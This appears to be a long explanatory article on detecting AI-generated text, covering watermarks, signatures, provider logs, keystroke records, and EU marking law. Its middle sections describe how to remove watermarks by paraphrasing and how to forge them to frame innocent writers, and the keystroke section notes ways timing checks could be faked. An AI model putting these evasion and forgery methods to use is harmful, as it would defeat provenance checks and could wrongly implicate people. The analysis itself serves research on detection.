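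This also avoids the limit that total variation distance places on style detectors, because that limit applies to a checker who has only the text. Aaronson's watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged for anyone without the key, but a long watermarked essay looks very different from human writing to someone who has it.

A watermark doesn't help with texts that have no entropy, such as a list of the first 1,000 primes. The list has almost no watermark whether a student or a model produced it, so the checker will normally flag neither, which is safer than falsely accusing the student.

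Not every watermark detector uses a calculated rate, though. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a score that a program had learned from examples of watermarked and ordinary text. They set its threshold at the level that 1% of human answers exceeded, as one would for a style detector. They also describe versions that calculate the probability of a chance match directly. The learned score detects more watermarked text, but when a very low false-positive rate matters, it is safer to use the calculated one or test the learned one on a great many human texts.

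Checking for several watermarks also increases false positives. A platform that tests every text against ten keys, each with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, will wrongly flag about 3 in 10,000 human texts. It can compensate by making each test strict enough to cut its false-positive rate tenfold.

Low error rates are possible only if the watermark is strong enough. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, catches about 80% of unedited 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). If 10% of the passages on a platform carried the watermark, about one flag in ten would be wrong. With the green-list test at *z* > 4 and a 98.4% catch rate, about one flag in 3,500 would be wrong. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because the green-list figure comes from a small, old model and a method that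 alters the model's probabilities, but it shows why a university should ask for the error rate behind a positive result. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

Dathathri and colleagues describe a watermark detector that abstains when a text's score is unclear, which keeps its errors low on the texts it does judge. Abstaining would suit a teacher better than a platform that has to decide about every post.

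A watermark check is therefore deterministic in two of the senses given at the beginning, because it follows an explicit rule and, with a fixed key and threshold, always gives the same answer for the same text. It isn't deterministic in the strict sense, because a person can write 130 green tokens out of 200 by chance. The operator can make this as unlikely as it wants by raising the threshold, but can't rule it out, and each increase makes the check miss more short watermarked texts.

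Anthropic calls a detected watermark "not fully conclusive" because even a correct detection shows only that Claude probably processed the text. If a student writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the whole translation will carry the watermark, although every idea in it is the student's. A negative result shows less still, since the text might even carry another company's watermark, which would need a different key to detect.

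## What weakens or forges a text watermark?

Ordinary rewording can erase most of a text watermark. When OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on 5 October 2026, it published detection rates for passages of different lengths and for edited text, all at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports the results for length, and 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in China Science Daily, gives those for editing:

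| Passage | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, psychology, unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, psychology, unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens, editing test, before any edits | 92% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

The 17% figure is for passages of about 300 words, and detection would probably be worse for passages half that long after the same edits. The editing test started from 92% instead of 95%, presumably because it used different passages. A 1% false-positive rate is high for anyone screening millions of texts, and a stricter threshold would lower every figure in the table.

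OpenAI says detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. They may also vary by language. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's textGrain technical report, told 樊 that engineers would have to retune the watermark for Chinese because settings chosen for English don't carry over.

OpenAI also says that textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", including SynthID-Text, but it gave no figures. In a newer comparison, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral reports detecting its own watermark in 91–95% of 256-token responses at a false-positive target of 0.1%. SynthID-Text and textGrain both did worse when Mistral compared versions that reduced the variety of a model's answers by similar amounts. Neither comparison is independent, and Mistral's figure is for unedited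 text, so it doesn't show how well the watermark survives editing.

One reason textGrain misses some short passages is that it is designed to leave the model some randomness. In Li's example, a sentence about the weather is equally likely to continue with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, and the model can produce either word with any key. In Aaronson's scheme, the key would completely determine the word, which leaves a stronger watermark.

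Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, show mathematically that the best possible detector can find Aaronson's watermark in a long, unedited text of *n* tokens as long as the model's chance of picking something other than the most likely token is well above 1/*n*. For textGrain's basic design, that chance has to be well above 1/√*n*. In a text of 10,000 tokens, those limits are roughly 0.01% and 1%. The difference therefore matters for very predictable text and disappears where the model has plenty of choice. They trace the difference to a detail of textGrain's design, and describe another watermark that keeps just as much randomness and is easier to detect. They also prove that OpenAI's detector, which adds up a score for each token, uses the evidence inefficiently, so a better detector might recognise more text that already carries the watermark.

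### Why a few edits do so much damage

A checker needs the preceding tokens to tell whether a token is marked, so replacing one word removes the evidence from that word and the ones just after it.

The earlier passage of 200 tokens has 130 green ones, which is 30 more than expected by chance and gives a *z* of 4.2. Suppose a writer changes a quarter of the tokens at random. If each green list depends on one preceding token, a token still counts as evidence only if it and the token before it are both unchanged. The chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, so the excess falls to about 17 green tokens. If each list depends on four preceding tokens, all five tokens must be unchanged, and the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%.

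| What the writer does | Expected green tokens | Expected *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 130 of 200 | 4.2 |
| Keeps only half of the passage | 65 of 100 | 3.0 |
| Changes a quarter of the tokens, lists depend on one token | 117 of 200 | 2.4 |
| Pastes the passage into 800 tokens of their own | 530 of 1,000 | 1.9 |
| Changes a quarter of the tokens, lists depend on four tokens | 107 of 200 | 1.0 |
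| Translates the passage with an unmarked tool | 100 of 200 | 0 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, a checker would catch about 98% of unedited passages like this one. After the edits, it would catch about half if the lists depend on one token and about 9% if they depend on four.

This illustration does not describe how textGrain works, but OpenAI's results show a similar pattern. If textGrain's scores follow a bell curve, the fall from 92% to 66% means that about 73% of the signal survived when a tenth of the words changed, and the fall to 17% means that about 37% survived when a quarter changed. If each synonym had removed only its own word's share of the signal, 90% and 75% would have survived. The estimate is rough because some passages carry a stronger watermark than others, but it suggests that each swap also removed signal from neighbouring words.

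A longer text can compensate for these edits, because the expected *z* is proportional to the surviving share of the signal and to the square root of the length. After the edits, a text would need about 630 tokens to reach a *z* of 4.2 again if the lists depend on one token, and about 3,550 if they depend on four. The watermark could therefore still be clear in a lightly edited book but not in a lightly edited email.

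Pasting, by contrast, leaves the 200 marked tokens intact, so a checker who tested the document in sections might find them. Each test would have to be stricter, though, as when a platform checks for several companies' watermarks.

Designers could make a watermark survive editing better by basing each list on fewer tokens. With a single green list for the whole text, 75% of the signal would survive. But an outsider could work out that list much more easily by studying the model's output, and could then use it to forge the watermark.

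### Rewording by another model

A writer can have a second model reword the whole text instead of replacing words by hand. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 how well this worked against the original green-list watermark. They had OPT-13B, an open model, continue news articles for about 300 tokens with the watermark on. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 99.8% of these passages. They then reworded the passages with either DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, or a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

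After one round of paraphrasing, the detector caught 80.7% of the passages reworded by DIPPER and 54.6% of those reworded by Llama 2. Paraphrasing the paraphrases lowered detection with either model to below 50% after two rounds and below 20% after five. Passages of 50 or 100 tokens were even easier to disguise, and after repeated paraphrasing the detector did about as well on them as random guessing.

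The rewording lowered the quality somewhat. Human raters scored how well the paraphrases preserved the content on a scale from 1 to 5, and 70% of DIPPER's and 83% of Llama 2's got a 4 or a 5. For DIPPER's fifth round, the share was 61%. In another test, a model answered questions about a different set of passages with 97% accuracy before paraphrasing and at least 95.5% after five rounds, so the paraphrases kept most of the facts. A spammer might accept that loss of quality, but a journalist probably wouldn't without checking every sentence.

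These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were small and companies have adopted other watermarks. Paraphrasing models have also improved, as Sadasivan and colleagues expected, so paraphrasing probably lowers quality less today. OpenAI's synonym test is the better guide to a current watermark, and it changed far fewer words than a full paraphrase does.

### Can any watermark survive a determined writer?

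*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can be "strong", meaning that nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. A "weak" watermark only has to survive specific changes, such as replacing a limited number of words.

Their argument starts from the observation that a cheating student doesn't need to preserve what the marked essay says. Any other essay that would get the same grade will do. The student can get one by repeating a simple procedure:

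1. Change a few words at random, for example by having a small unmarked model fill in a blanked-out phrase.
2. Ask a judge, which can be another model, whether the new version answers the prompt at least as well.
3. Keep the new version if it does, and go back to the previous one if it doesn't.

After enough rounds of small changes, the essay is close to a random choice from all the good essays that such changes can reach. A watermark with a low false-positive rate can cover only a small share of those essays, because otherwise it would flag many texts unrelated to the model. The final version is therefore almost certainly unmarked. The student can do this without the key and without knowing which watermark the company uses.

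The proof assumes that the student has a reliable judge of quality, and that a series of small changes can lead to very different essays without producing bad ones along the way. Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging an answer is usually easier than writing it, so the watermarked model itself could act as the judge. The second assumption is less certain. Changing the culprit in a detective story means changing the clues, the alibi and the ending together, and a version with only some of those changes would make no sense. A loosely structured essay has many more intermediate versions that make sense.

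The procedure worked in their tests on three watermarks, with Llama 2 as the marked model. For the green-list watermark, the average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to flag even at a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 compared each final text with the original, scoring 1 if it strongly preferred the new text, −1 if it strongly preferred the old one and 0 otherwise. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09. They probably overstate the attack's performance slightly, because they include only texts from which it removed the watermark and count a slight preference for the original as 0.

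Zhang and colleagues also expect better models to make watermarks easier to remove. A user could add conditions to the prompt until only one good answer satisfies them all, leaving the model no choices in which to hide a pattern. Models in 2023 weren't good enough at following such conditions for this attack to be practical, and the researchers presented it only as a thought experiment.

The usual reply is that removing a watermark still takes effort or lowers the text's quality. Zhang and colleagues' procedure consults a judge at every step, though they acknowledge that more efficient attacks may exist for particular watermarks. The procedure can also change the content, which matters much more for a legal memo than for a school essay. Someone with a good unmarked model could write the text with that model instead. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a writer may want a stronger, marked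 model for the content and a weaker, unmarked one only for rewording.

The reply is convincing for people who won't make any effort, and there may be many of them. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weak watermarks can make cheating less convenient and help keep AI text out of training data. Li says that textGrain's main practical use for now is against people who copy and paste AI text without changing it. Paraphrasing takes little effort, and software does most of it, so the effort is unlikely to be a lasting obstacle for anyone prepared to try.

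### Forging a watermark

Spoofing means making a text carry the watermark of a model that didn't write it. Someone might do this to make an innocent writer look like a cheat, or to embarrass an AI company by attributing an offensive text to its model.

An attacker can forge a watermark by learning its pattern from the model's output. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times and counted which words tended to follow each of 181 common English words. From these counts they estimated the green lists without seeing the key, and built a tool that suggested green words to a human writer. The detector's AUROC then fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, which means it nearly always gave the forged human text a higher score than the model's real output.

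This worked partly because each list depended on only one preceding token, so there were just 181 lists to learn. If the lists had depended on four tokens, the same words would have formed about a billion combinations. SynthID-Text uses four, which would make this attack much harder but also makes the watermark more fragile when the text is edited. Longer contexts don't rule out forgery. Sadasivan and colleagues mention later work in which researchers trained a second model to imitate a watermarked model's output, including the watermark pattern.

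Someone can also forge a watermarked passage without knowing the pattern, by taking a watermarked answer from the model and changing one word, such as "safe" to "unsafe". In the 200-token example, this would lower *z* by about 0.1 at most, so the detector would still attribute the passage to the model. Making the watermark more resistant to editing makes this kind of forgery easier, because the watermark also survives edits that introduce false statements.

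The calculated false-positive rate covers only chance matches, not forgeries. At the earlier rate of 1 in 75,000 for 130 green tokens out of 200, chance would produce about 13 matches that strong among a million human texts. If somebody had forged a watermark on one in 10,000 of those texts, forgeries would add another 100. A forger can also target a particular person, so the rate across all texts may be a poor guide to whether a single accusation is correct.

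### What a result means

Even a genuine watermark doesn't show who had the ideas, as with the Polish essay that Claude translated. ArentFox Schiff warns that AI-assisted editing could also cause a detector to flag a mostly human-written passage.

The stronger the watermark, the less editing this takes. Suppose a student writes a 1,000-token essay, a model rewrites some of the sentences, and 65% of the model's tokens are green, as in the running example. At a 1% false-positive rate, the essay reaches the threshold on average once the model has replaced about 245 tokens, or a quarter of the text. If a stronger watermark made 80% of the model's tokens green, replacing about 125 would be enough.

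A teacher who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the model rewrote a quarter of the essay or produced all of it. Li confirms this limit of current watermarks, which measure how well tokens match a key, regardless of which ideas matter. According to OpenAI's documents, a textGrain result also doesn't identify the user's account, establish copyright or legal responsibility, or show whether the text is true.

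If the detector really flags 1% of unmarked texts, the editing results imply that a positive multiplies the odds that an OpenAI model processed the text by 92 for unedited 400-token passages, and by 17 for those with a quarter of the words replaced. A negative divides those odds by about 12 for the unedited passages, but only by about 1.2 for the edited ones. So after editing, a positive is still fairly strong evidence that an OpenAI model processed the text, but a negative is almost no evidence that one didn't.

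A negative result from one company's detector is even weaker evidence that no AI wrote the text. If OpenAI's models wrote a third of all AI texts and nobody edited any of them, a negative from OpenAI's detector would lower the odds of AI authorship by only 30%. Anthropic says that even Claude's own text may show no mark, for example if the passage is very short, someone edited it heavily, or the model or platform didn't support marking when the user generated it. A student therefore can't prove that an essay is their own work by showing that it has no watermark.

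### Who should be able to check?

A public detector would help readers, editors and people facing accusations, but it would also let a writer keep rewording a marked text and checking it until the watermark was gone. Li says that unrestricted access would amount to handing out a tool for removing watermarks, and that any wider release should limit who can use the detector and how often. OpenAI instead cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping it off the public web at launch. For now, approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

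ArentFox Schiff points out that when a detector is private, only the company with the key can run the test, so nobody else can confirm the result. A student accused on the basis of a watermark would have to trust that the company ran the test properly, and might never learn how strong the match was.

Publishing the key would solve that problem but cause worse ones. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that readers would no longer have to trust the company not to issue false positives, but outsiders could break the green-list watermark more easily and might learn to put it on other text. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the check, from public verifiability, where anyone can confirm a result but only the company can create a valid mark. If anyone who can check for the mark can also create it, a positive result no longer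 shows where the text came from. *DHMark* also describes an existing method that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to let outsiders confirm, without learning the key, that a company ran its private detector correctly. That could give an accused student a reason to trust the result, though it wouldn't show how the watermark got into the essay.

A compromise is to let the public use a detector without revealing how it works. The danger then depends on how much repeated checking helps an attacker. In one of Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who could see the detector's scores chose the lowest-scoring paraphrase of each passage, which reduced detection from 99.8% to 4%. But five rounds of paraphrasing without access to the detector had already reduced detection to below 20%, so most of the drop didn't depend on access.

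*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about removal and proposes a defence against forgery. The company marks its text with two keys, offers a public detector for one and keeps the other private. A forger can adjust a text until it passes the public detector, but can't check whether it also matches the private key. When the researchers tested both keys privately, they caught most of the forgeries that had passed the public detector, including ones by attackers who adapted to the defence. Access to the public detector made the watermark only slightly easier to remove. The researchers ran these tests on their own watermarks and open-weight models, so a company would still have to try the attacks on its own system. If the results hold there, fear of removal is a fairly weak reason to keep a detector private, because anyone willing to paraphrase a text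 can already remove most watermarks without using a detector.

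## Can the origin of a text be proved by records and signatures?

A digital signature can prove that somebody with a particular secret key approved an exact sequence of words, and an AI company's log can show that its model produced them. Both checks are much closer to certain than style detectors or watermarks. But neither shows who composed the text. Changing a single word invalidates a signature, and heavier rewording makes a log search unreliable.

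### What a signature proves

To sign a text, a program reduces it to a number called a hash. It then combines the hash with the signer's private key to produce a second number, the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can recover the hash from the signature and compare it with the hash of the text they received.

The method works even with numbers small enough to check by hand. Let the hash be the remainder when the sum of the letters' positions in the alphabet is divided by 33. For "cat" the sum is 3 + 1 + 20 = 24, so the hash is also 24. If the private key is 7, the signer raises 24 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 18, as the signature. The public key is 3, so the checker raises 18 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 24, which matches the hash.

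| Text received | Its hash | Hash recovered from the signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 24 | 24 | valid |
| cut | 11 | 24 | invalid |
| act | 24 | 24 | valid, wrongly |

Changing one letter breaks the check, but swapping two letters doesn't, because this toy hash ignores their order. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can practically find two texts with the same hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "Hello world" begins 64ec88ca and the hash of "Hello World" begins a591a6d4. Real keys are also hundreds of digits long, because with numbers as small as 33 and 3, anyone could work out the private key, 7.

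If the algorithm is secure and nobody has stolen the key, a valid signature means that the key holder signed exactly these words. That is close to deterministic detection in the strict sense, but it detects only that the key holder approved the text. A student can sign a chatbot's essay as easily as their own. If an AI company signed everything its model wrote, a valid signature would show that the words came out of the model, but the user might have written them and asked the model to repeat them.

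A signed date can prove that a text is older than a particular model. C2PA (2025), the industry group behind the main standard for signed metadata, describes how a trusted time-stamping authority can confirm that an exact file existed at a given moment. An essay with a valid time-stamp from 2021 can't have come from ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet. But nobody can get a 2021 time-stamp now, and one from today doesn't rule out any current model.

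### Why plain text loses its metadata

A C2PA record contains statements about a file, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the record to the file's contents. Software signs the statements and the hash "on behalf of the signer", in the words of C2PA's specification. A certificate identifies the signer, and a checker can check whether an authority on C2PA's trust list issued it, much as a browser does with a website's certificate.

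According to C2PA, a valid record shows that a trusted signer made the statements in it and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the statements are true. If a word processor signs a statement that a person wrote a document, the reader still has to ask how the word processor could have verified that.

An image or a PDF can hold such a record outside its visible content, but someone who copies text from a PDF into an email usually copies only the characters. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that even a whole file can lose its record when somebody uploads it or converts it to another format. When OpenAI's image-checking tool finds no record, its result is therefore inconclusive. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to supported files that Claude produces, such as images, but relies on its watermark for text.

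The C2PA standard now includes three ways to attach a record to text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements them. A web page can hold the record in its HTML, a program can hold it in a comment, and plain text can hold it as a string of invisible characters.

These characters come from Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. Unicode includes 256 "variation selectors", which are invisible and normally control which form of the preceding character is shown. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the record can be written as one invisible character. "Hello world." looks the same but is followed by a long string of invisible characters. The checker removes them, calculates the hash of the visible text and compares it with the hash in the record.

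The tail can survive when somebody copies the whole text, but not much else. Copying only the first paragraph leaves the tail out, while copying only the last paragraph keeps it but means the hash no longer matches. Correcting one typo also breaks the match. Removing the tail on purpose is trivial, and *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, has a function that does it. According to the library's documentation, the standard recommends invisible characters only where no other method is feasible.

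In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (2026), a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley also object that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for them, though they concede that it probably won't disrupt searching or display. According to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the EU's code of practice on marking AI content treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata.

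### Searching a provider's logs

A log avoids the problem of lost metadata because the record stays with the company instead of traveling with the text. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposed that AI companies store everything their models write and let people search it. An unaltered copy of a stored answer always matches, however large the database is.

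For a long passage, an exact match is almost conclusive evidence that the match isn't a coincidence. Suppose a writer's version of a 300-word answer depends on only 100 choices, each between two equally likely wordings. The chance that it matches one particular stored answer is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Even with two billion stored answers, the chance that it matches any of them is about 1 in 600 billion billion. (The list of primes is still an exception.)

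The match doesn't show who copied whom. The writer may have copied the model, or may have asked the model to proofread a finished essay that needed no corrections. The writer and the model may also have copied the same source, since models can recite famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest that companies also search their training data to recognise recited texts.

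Their suggestion to search each prompt together with the answer would make this problem worse. It is meant to catch users who evade a log by generating an essay in small pieces, but the database would then also contain every human-written essay pasted into a chatbot for feedback. A malicious student could even put a classmate's essay there. To clear the classmate, the company would have to check whether the words first appeared in the prompt or in the answer, or the classmate would need a reliable record that the essay already existed.

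### Similar texts and false matches

An exact search misses a text if somebody has changed a word in every sentence, so Krishna and colleagues also searched for similar answers. Their best method found the closest stored answer with a standard search algorithm and then measured how many words the two texts shared:

Overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the text + words in the stored answer)

Suppose a model wrote "The treaty failed because neither side trusted the other", and the sentence was stored. A student changes it to "The treaty collapsed because neither side trusted its rival". Each sentence has nine words and they share six, so 12 of the 18 words overlap, a score of 0.67. Another student independently writes "The treaty failed because both governments wanted a war", which shares four words with the stored sentence and scores 0.44. A threshold of 0.6 separates these two students,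 but a heavier paraphrase would fall below it, and an honest student could easily write a sentence closer to the stored one.

Approximate matching therefore has false positives and false negatives, as a style detector does. In the experiments, it still did much better than the alternatives of the time. With a 1% false-positive rate and a database of 3,000 answers, it caught 96–98% of heavily paraphrased texts of about 300 tokens. The green-list watermark caught 51–56% on the two models where the researchers could test it. When passages were only 20 words long, approximate matching caught fewer than 25% of paraphrases.

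Larger databases make the task harder because they contain more answers that might resemble a human text by chance. When Krishna and colleagues increased the database from one million to 15 million texts, the share of paraphrases caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on passages modelled on old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% on Wikipedia-style passages. They call the decline small, citing the figure for books, but the Wikipedia result seems more relevant to homework, where thousands of students ask about the same subjects.

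Even 15 million answers is a small number compared with the two billion monthly visits ChatGPT received in 2023. Suppose a company set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate with 15 million answers and kept it there as the database grew to two billion. If every stored answer had the same independent chance of an accidental match, the false-positive rate would rise to about 74%. The true rate would probably be lower, because accidental matches cluster on popular subjects, but the company would still have to raise the threshold a good deal and would then miss more paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting a teacher search only answers from the weeks of an assignment, which helps, but one week at ChatGPT's 2023 traffic would still be over 400 million answers.

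Repeated paraphrasing also makes it harder to match a text to a log. Five rounds can reduce the accuracy of a similarity search by 75%, according to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field.

A platform without access to any company's log could build a substitute. In *SEFD* (2024), a program runs a style detector on each incoming text and stores those that seem to be new AI text, so that it can recognise later paraphrases. This requires one threshold for the detector and another for similarity. It also assumes that the platform sees the original before the paraphrase, which doesn't happen if a student hands in only the paraphrase. And if the detector wrongly flags a human text, the program stores that text too, and may then flag other people who write something similar.

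### Storage, privacy and missing providers

Storage is probably the smallest obstacle to keeping records of generated text. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's visitors in 2023 generated about a trillion tokens a month, which would fit in five terabytes, or about one portable hard disk. A hundred times as much text would still take up less than 1% of the size they give for Google's search index.

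Searching is also practical. Extrapolating from their tests, the researchers estimate that one similarity search through two billion answers would take a laptop 130 seconds. A million searches would take one laptop about four years, but a thousand similar machines could finish in a day and a half. An exact search is much faster because the company can look up hashes instead of comparing texts.

Privacy is a more serious problem. Even a search tool that returns only "yes" or "no" can reveal whether somebody used the model to write a particular letter, if the person searching can guess roughly what the letter says. Krishna and colleagues recommend limiting the number of searches and admitting only trusted users, such as teachers who agree not to misuse the tool. A company could also delete the text and keep only hashes of short passages, but it could then find only exact copies.

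European data-protection law lets people ask companies to delete their data, and someone could use that right to hide an AI-generated essay. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection is a good enough reason to override such requests, but they are computer scientists, and it isn't clear that they are right about the law. In 2023, OpenAI kept deleted chats for 30 days, so a student could delete a chat at the start of a two-month assignment and the record would be gone by the deadline.

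Each log covers only one company's models, and somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no log. The news-technology body IPTC (2026) notes that fact checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI company's system separately. A teacher with thirty essays would likewise have to check each one against every company's text logs. A shared search tool could remove this repetition if every major company took part, but "no match" could still mean that the text came from an open-weight model, that the chat had been deleted, or that the text had been paraphrased well.

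### Records of how a person wrote

Writers can also keep records. A document's edit history shows whether 800 words appeared all at once or were added over several evenings, and a keystroke log adds the exact time of each key press. Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that software has to collect this information as the person writes, because nobody can recover it from a finished document.

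An edit history can reveal pasted text, but not an AI essay that someone reads on a phone and types into a laptop. Keystroke timing can often reveal such retyping. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) collected 4,992 essays that online workers had written before ChatGPT's release, then paid other workers to retype 500 of the better ones. A program distinguished composing from retyping with 99% accuracy. People composing paused more before words and sentences, deleted more, and went back to insert text, while people retyping mostly typed straight through.

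But the workers who retyped the essays had no reason to hide it. A student who expects a check can add pauses, or delete a sentence and retype it. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025), Mehta, Kumar and colleagues tested a harder case by asking 90 participants, mostly students, to paraphrase a chatbot's answers as they typed. Across several datasets and tests, their programs had F1 scores between 64% and 96% on people whose typing wasn't in the training data. The researchers assume that the student works in a locked editor that blocks pasting, and that nobody can feed fake keystrokes into the log.

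In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) argues that some features of typing are hard to fake. People composing text tend to pause longer before difficult content because they are still working out what to say. Condrey measures this with a rank correlation between the difficulty of each token and the pause before it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for retyping.

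To fake this, a cheat would have to put the right pauses before the right words throughout the text. Condrey, who works for a company in this business, says no current attack does so. But this may not be much of an obstacle for long, because a language model can calculate how predictable each word is, and a program that types an essay automatically could presumably pause longer before the less predictable ones.

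Condrey's own test, which included forged timing as well as simple copying, produced an AUROC of 0.83. Under a simple bell-curve model of the scores, a check that wrongly rejected 1% of honest writers would catch only about 16% of the fakes.

Keystroke records can also identify the writer. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to pick out one person among 1,000. Condrey proposes rounding all times down to a multiple of five milliseconds, which blurs the fine rhythm that identifies a typist but barely affects a two-second pause for thought. That seems sensible, but Condrey estimated the privacy benefit from earlier studies rather than measuring it.

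Cheating is harder when writing is supervised. If 30 students write for an hour in a room without phones, and the supervisor earns $30 an hour, supervision costs $1 per essay. That is far less than the $14.10 for five expert readers, and the evidence is better. But nobody can write a thesis or a novel this way, and supervising people at home means filming them, when a phone could still be just outside the picture.

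Even a perfect record of the typing wouldn't show where the ideas came from. A student can ask a chatbot for an argument and an outline, then write every sentence themselves. Only a record that includes the prompts, like the one Dycke and colleagues collected, would reveal this, and only if the student used the chatbot inside the monitored editor.

### Certifying human work instead

AI companies' logs and watermarks will always miss some models, so an alternative is to certify what people write. Mehta and colleagues propose that students submit a keystroke log along with each essay as proof of authorship. The writing software could check the log and sign the result, so that nobody could attach the certificate to a different essay. This wouldn't require cooperation from AI companies and would work equally well against open-weight models.

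The certificate would be only as good as the check behind it. Suppose that students hand in 1,000 essays, that 100 of them are retyped AI text, and that the check wrongly refuses 1% of the honest writers:

| Retyped AI essays that the check catches | Honest essays certified | AI essays certified | AI share of certified essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 891 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 16% | 891 | 84 | 8.6% |

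The first row treats Crossley and colleagues' 99% accuracy as the catch rate, and the second uses the estimate from Condrey's harder test. The certificate is very informative if students don't try to disguise their retyping. If they do, 8.6% of the certified essays are AI-generated, barely below the 10% among all essays.

The 1% of honest writers who are refused a certificate would come disproportionately from certain groups. People who dictate produce no keystrokes while composing, and people who write their first draft on paper type like someone copying. Condrey lists others whom the check may misjudge, including people with motor impairments, screen reader users, people typing on phones, and second-language writers, who may hesitate over words even when copying them. Most of the data also comes from languages written in the Latin alphabet. However, Condrey cites a large study of writing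 tests in which keystroke checks showed negligible differences in fairness between demographic groups.

Certification is easier to defend while it is optional and rare, because a text without a certificate then doesn't stand out. If most writers certified their texts, readers would start to suspect the rest, including people who simply object to having their typing recorded. A journalist's anonymous source might have a particularly good reason to refuse, since typing rhythm can identify a person.

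A signed statement, in which the writer declares that they wrote the text or explains how they used AI, avoids nearly all of these exclusions. It costs almost nothing and requires no surveillance. It may also discourage some people from cheating, because a false declaration is a clearer offence than an undisclosed use of AI. But it proves only that the person made the statement, and an institution that doubts it needs other evidence to show that it is false.

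## Who marks AI-generated text today, and what incentives and laws decide it?

Several large AI companies now watermark their models' text, mainly because EU law began to require it in August 2026. Until then, most companies had little reason to. Watermarks mostly benefit teachers, editors and platforms, but it is users who choose the chatbot. They may not want anyone to know they used AI, and they can switch to a rival that doesn't watermark its text.

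### The cost of marking alone

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, which follows a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI held back a text watermark for ChatGPT that had been ready for nearly a year. In a survey, almost 30% of users had told the company they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and, by the Journal's account, a rival didn't. The actual loss of users would probably have been smaller, because saying this in a survey is easier than changing chatbots. OpenAI also had technical objections to the watermark.

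An example with invented numbers shows why each company might wait for the others. Two companies have 100 million users each, and if only one of them marks its text, 15 million of its users move to the other. Marking also has a benefit that both share, such as making it easier to keep AI text out of their training data. For each company that marks, this is worth as much to both of them as 4 million extra users. The table gives the result for A, then for B:

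| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 108, 108 | 89, 119 |
| **A doesn't mark** | 119, 89 | 100, 100 |

Both companies do better if both mark than if neither does. But each company gains 11 by not marking, whatever the other decides, so neither will mark unless something lowers the payoff from not marking.

Google is an apparent counterexample. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google as saying in October 2024 that SynthID-Text was already running in its Gemini chatbots, for millions of users. No law required that at the time. But users have little reason to leave over a watermark that they can't see and their teachers can't check. The detector probably poses more commercial risk than the watermark, so companies have a reason unrelated to accuracy to restrict their detectors.

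### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that generated text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification matters for text because rewording removes most watermarks.

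The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Mondaq mentions an earlier proposal that would have paused the duty until February 2027.

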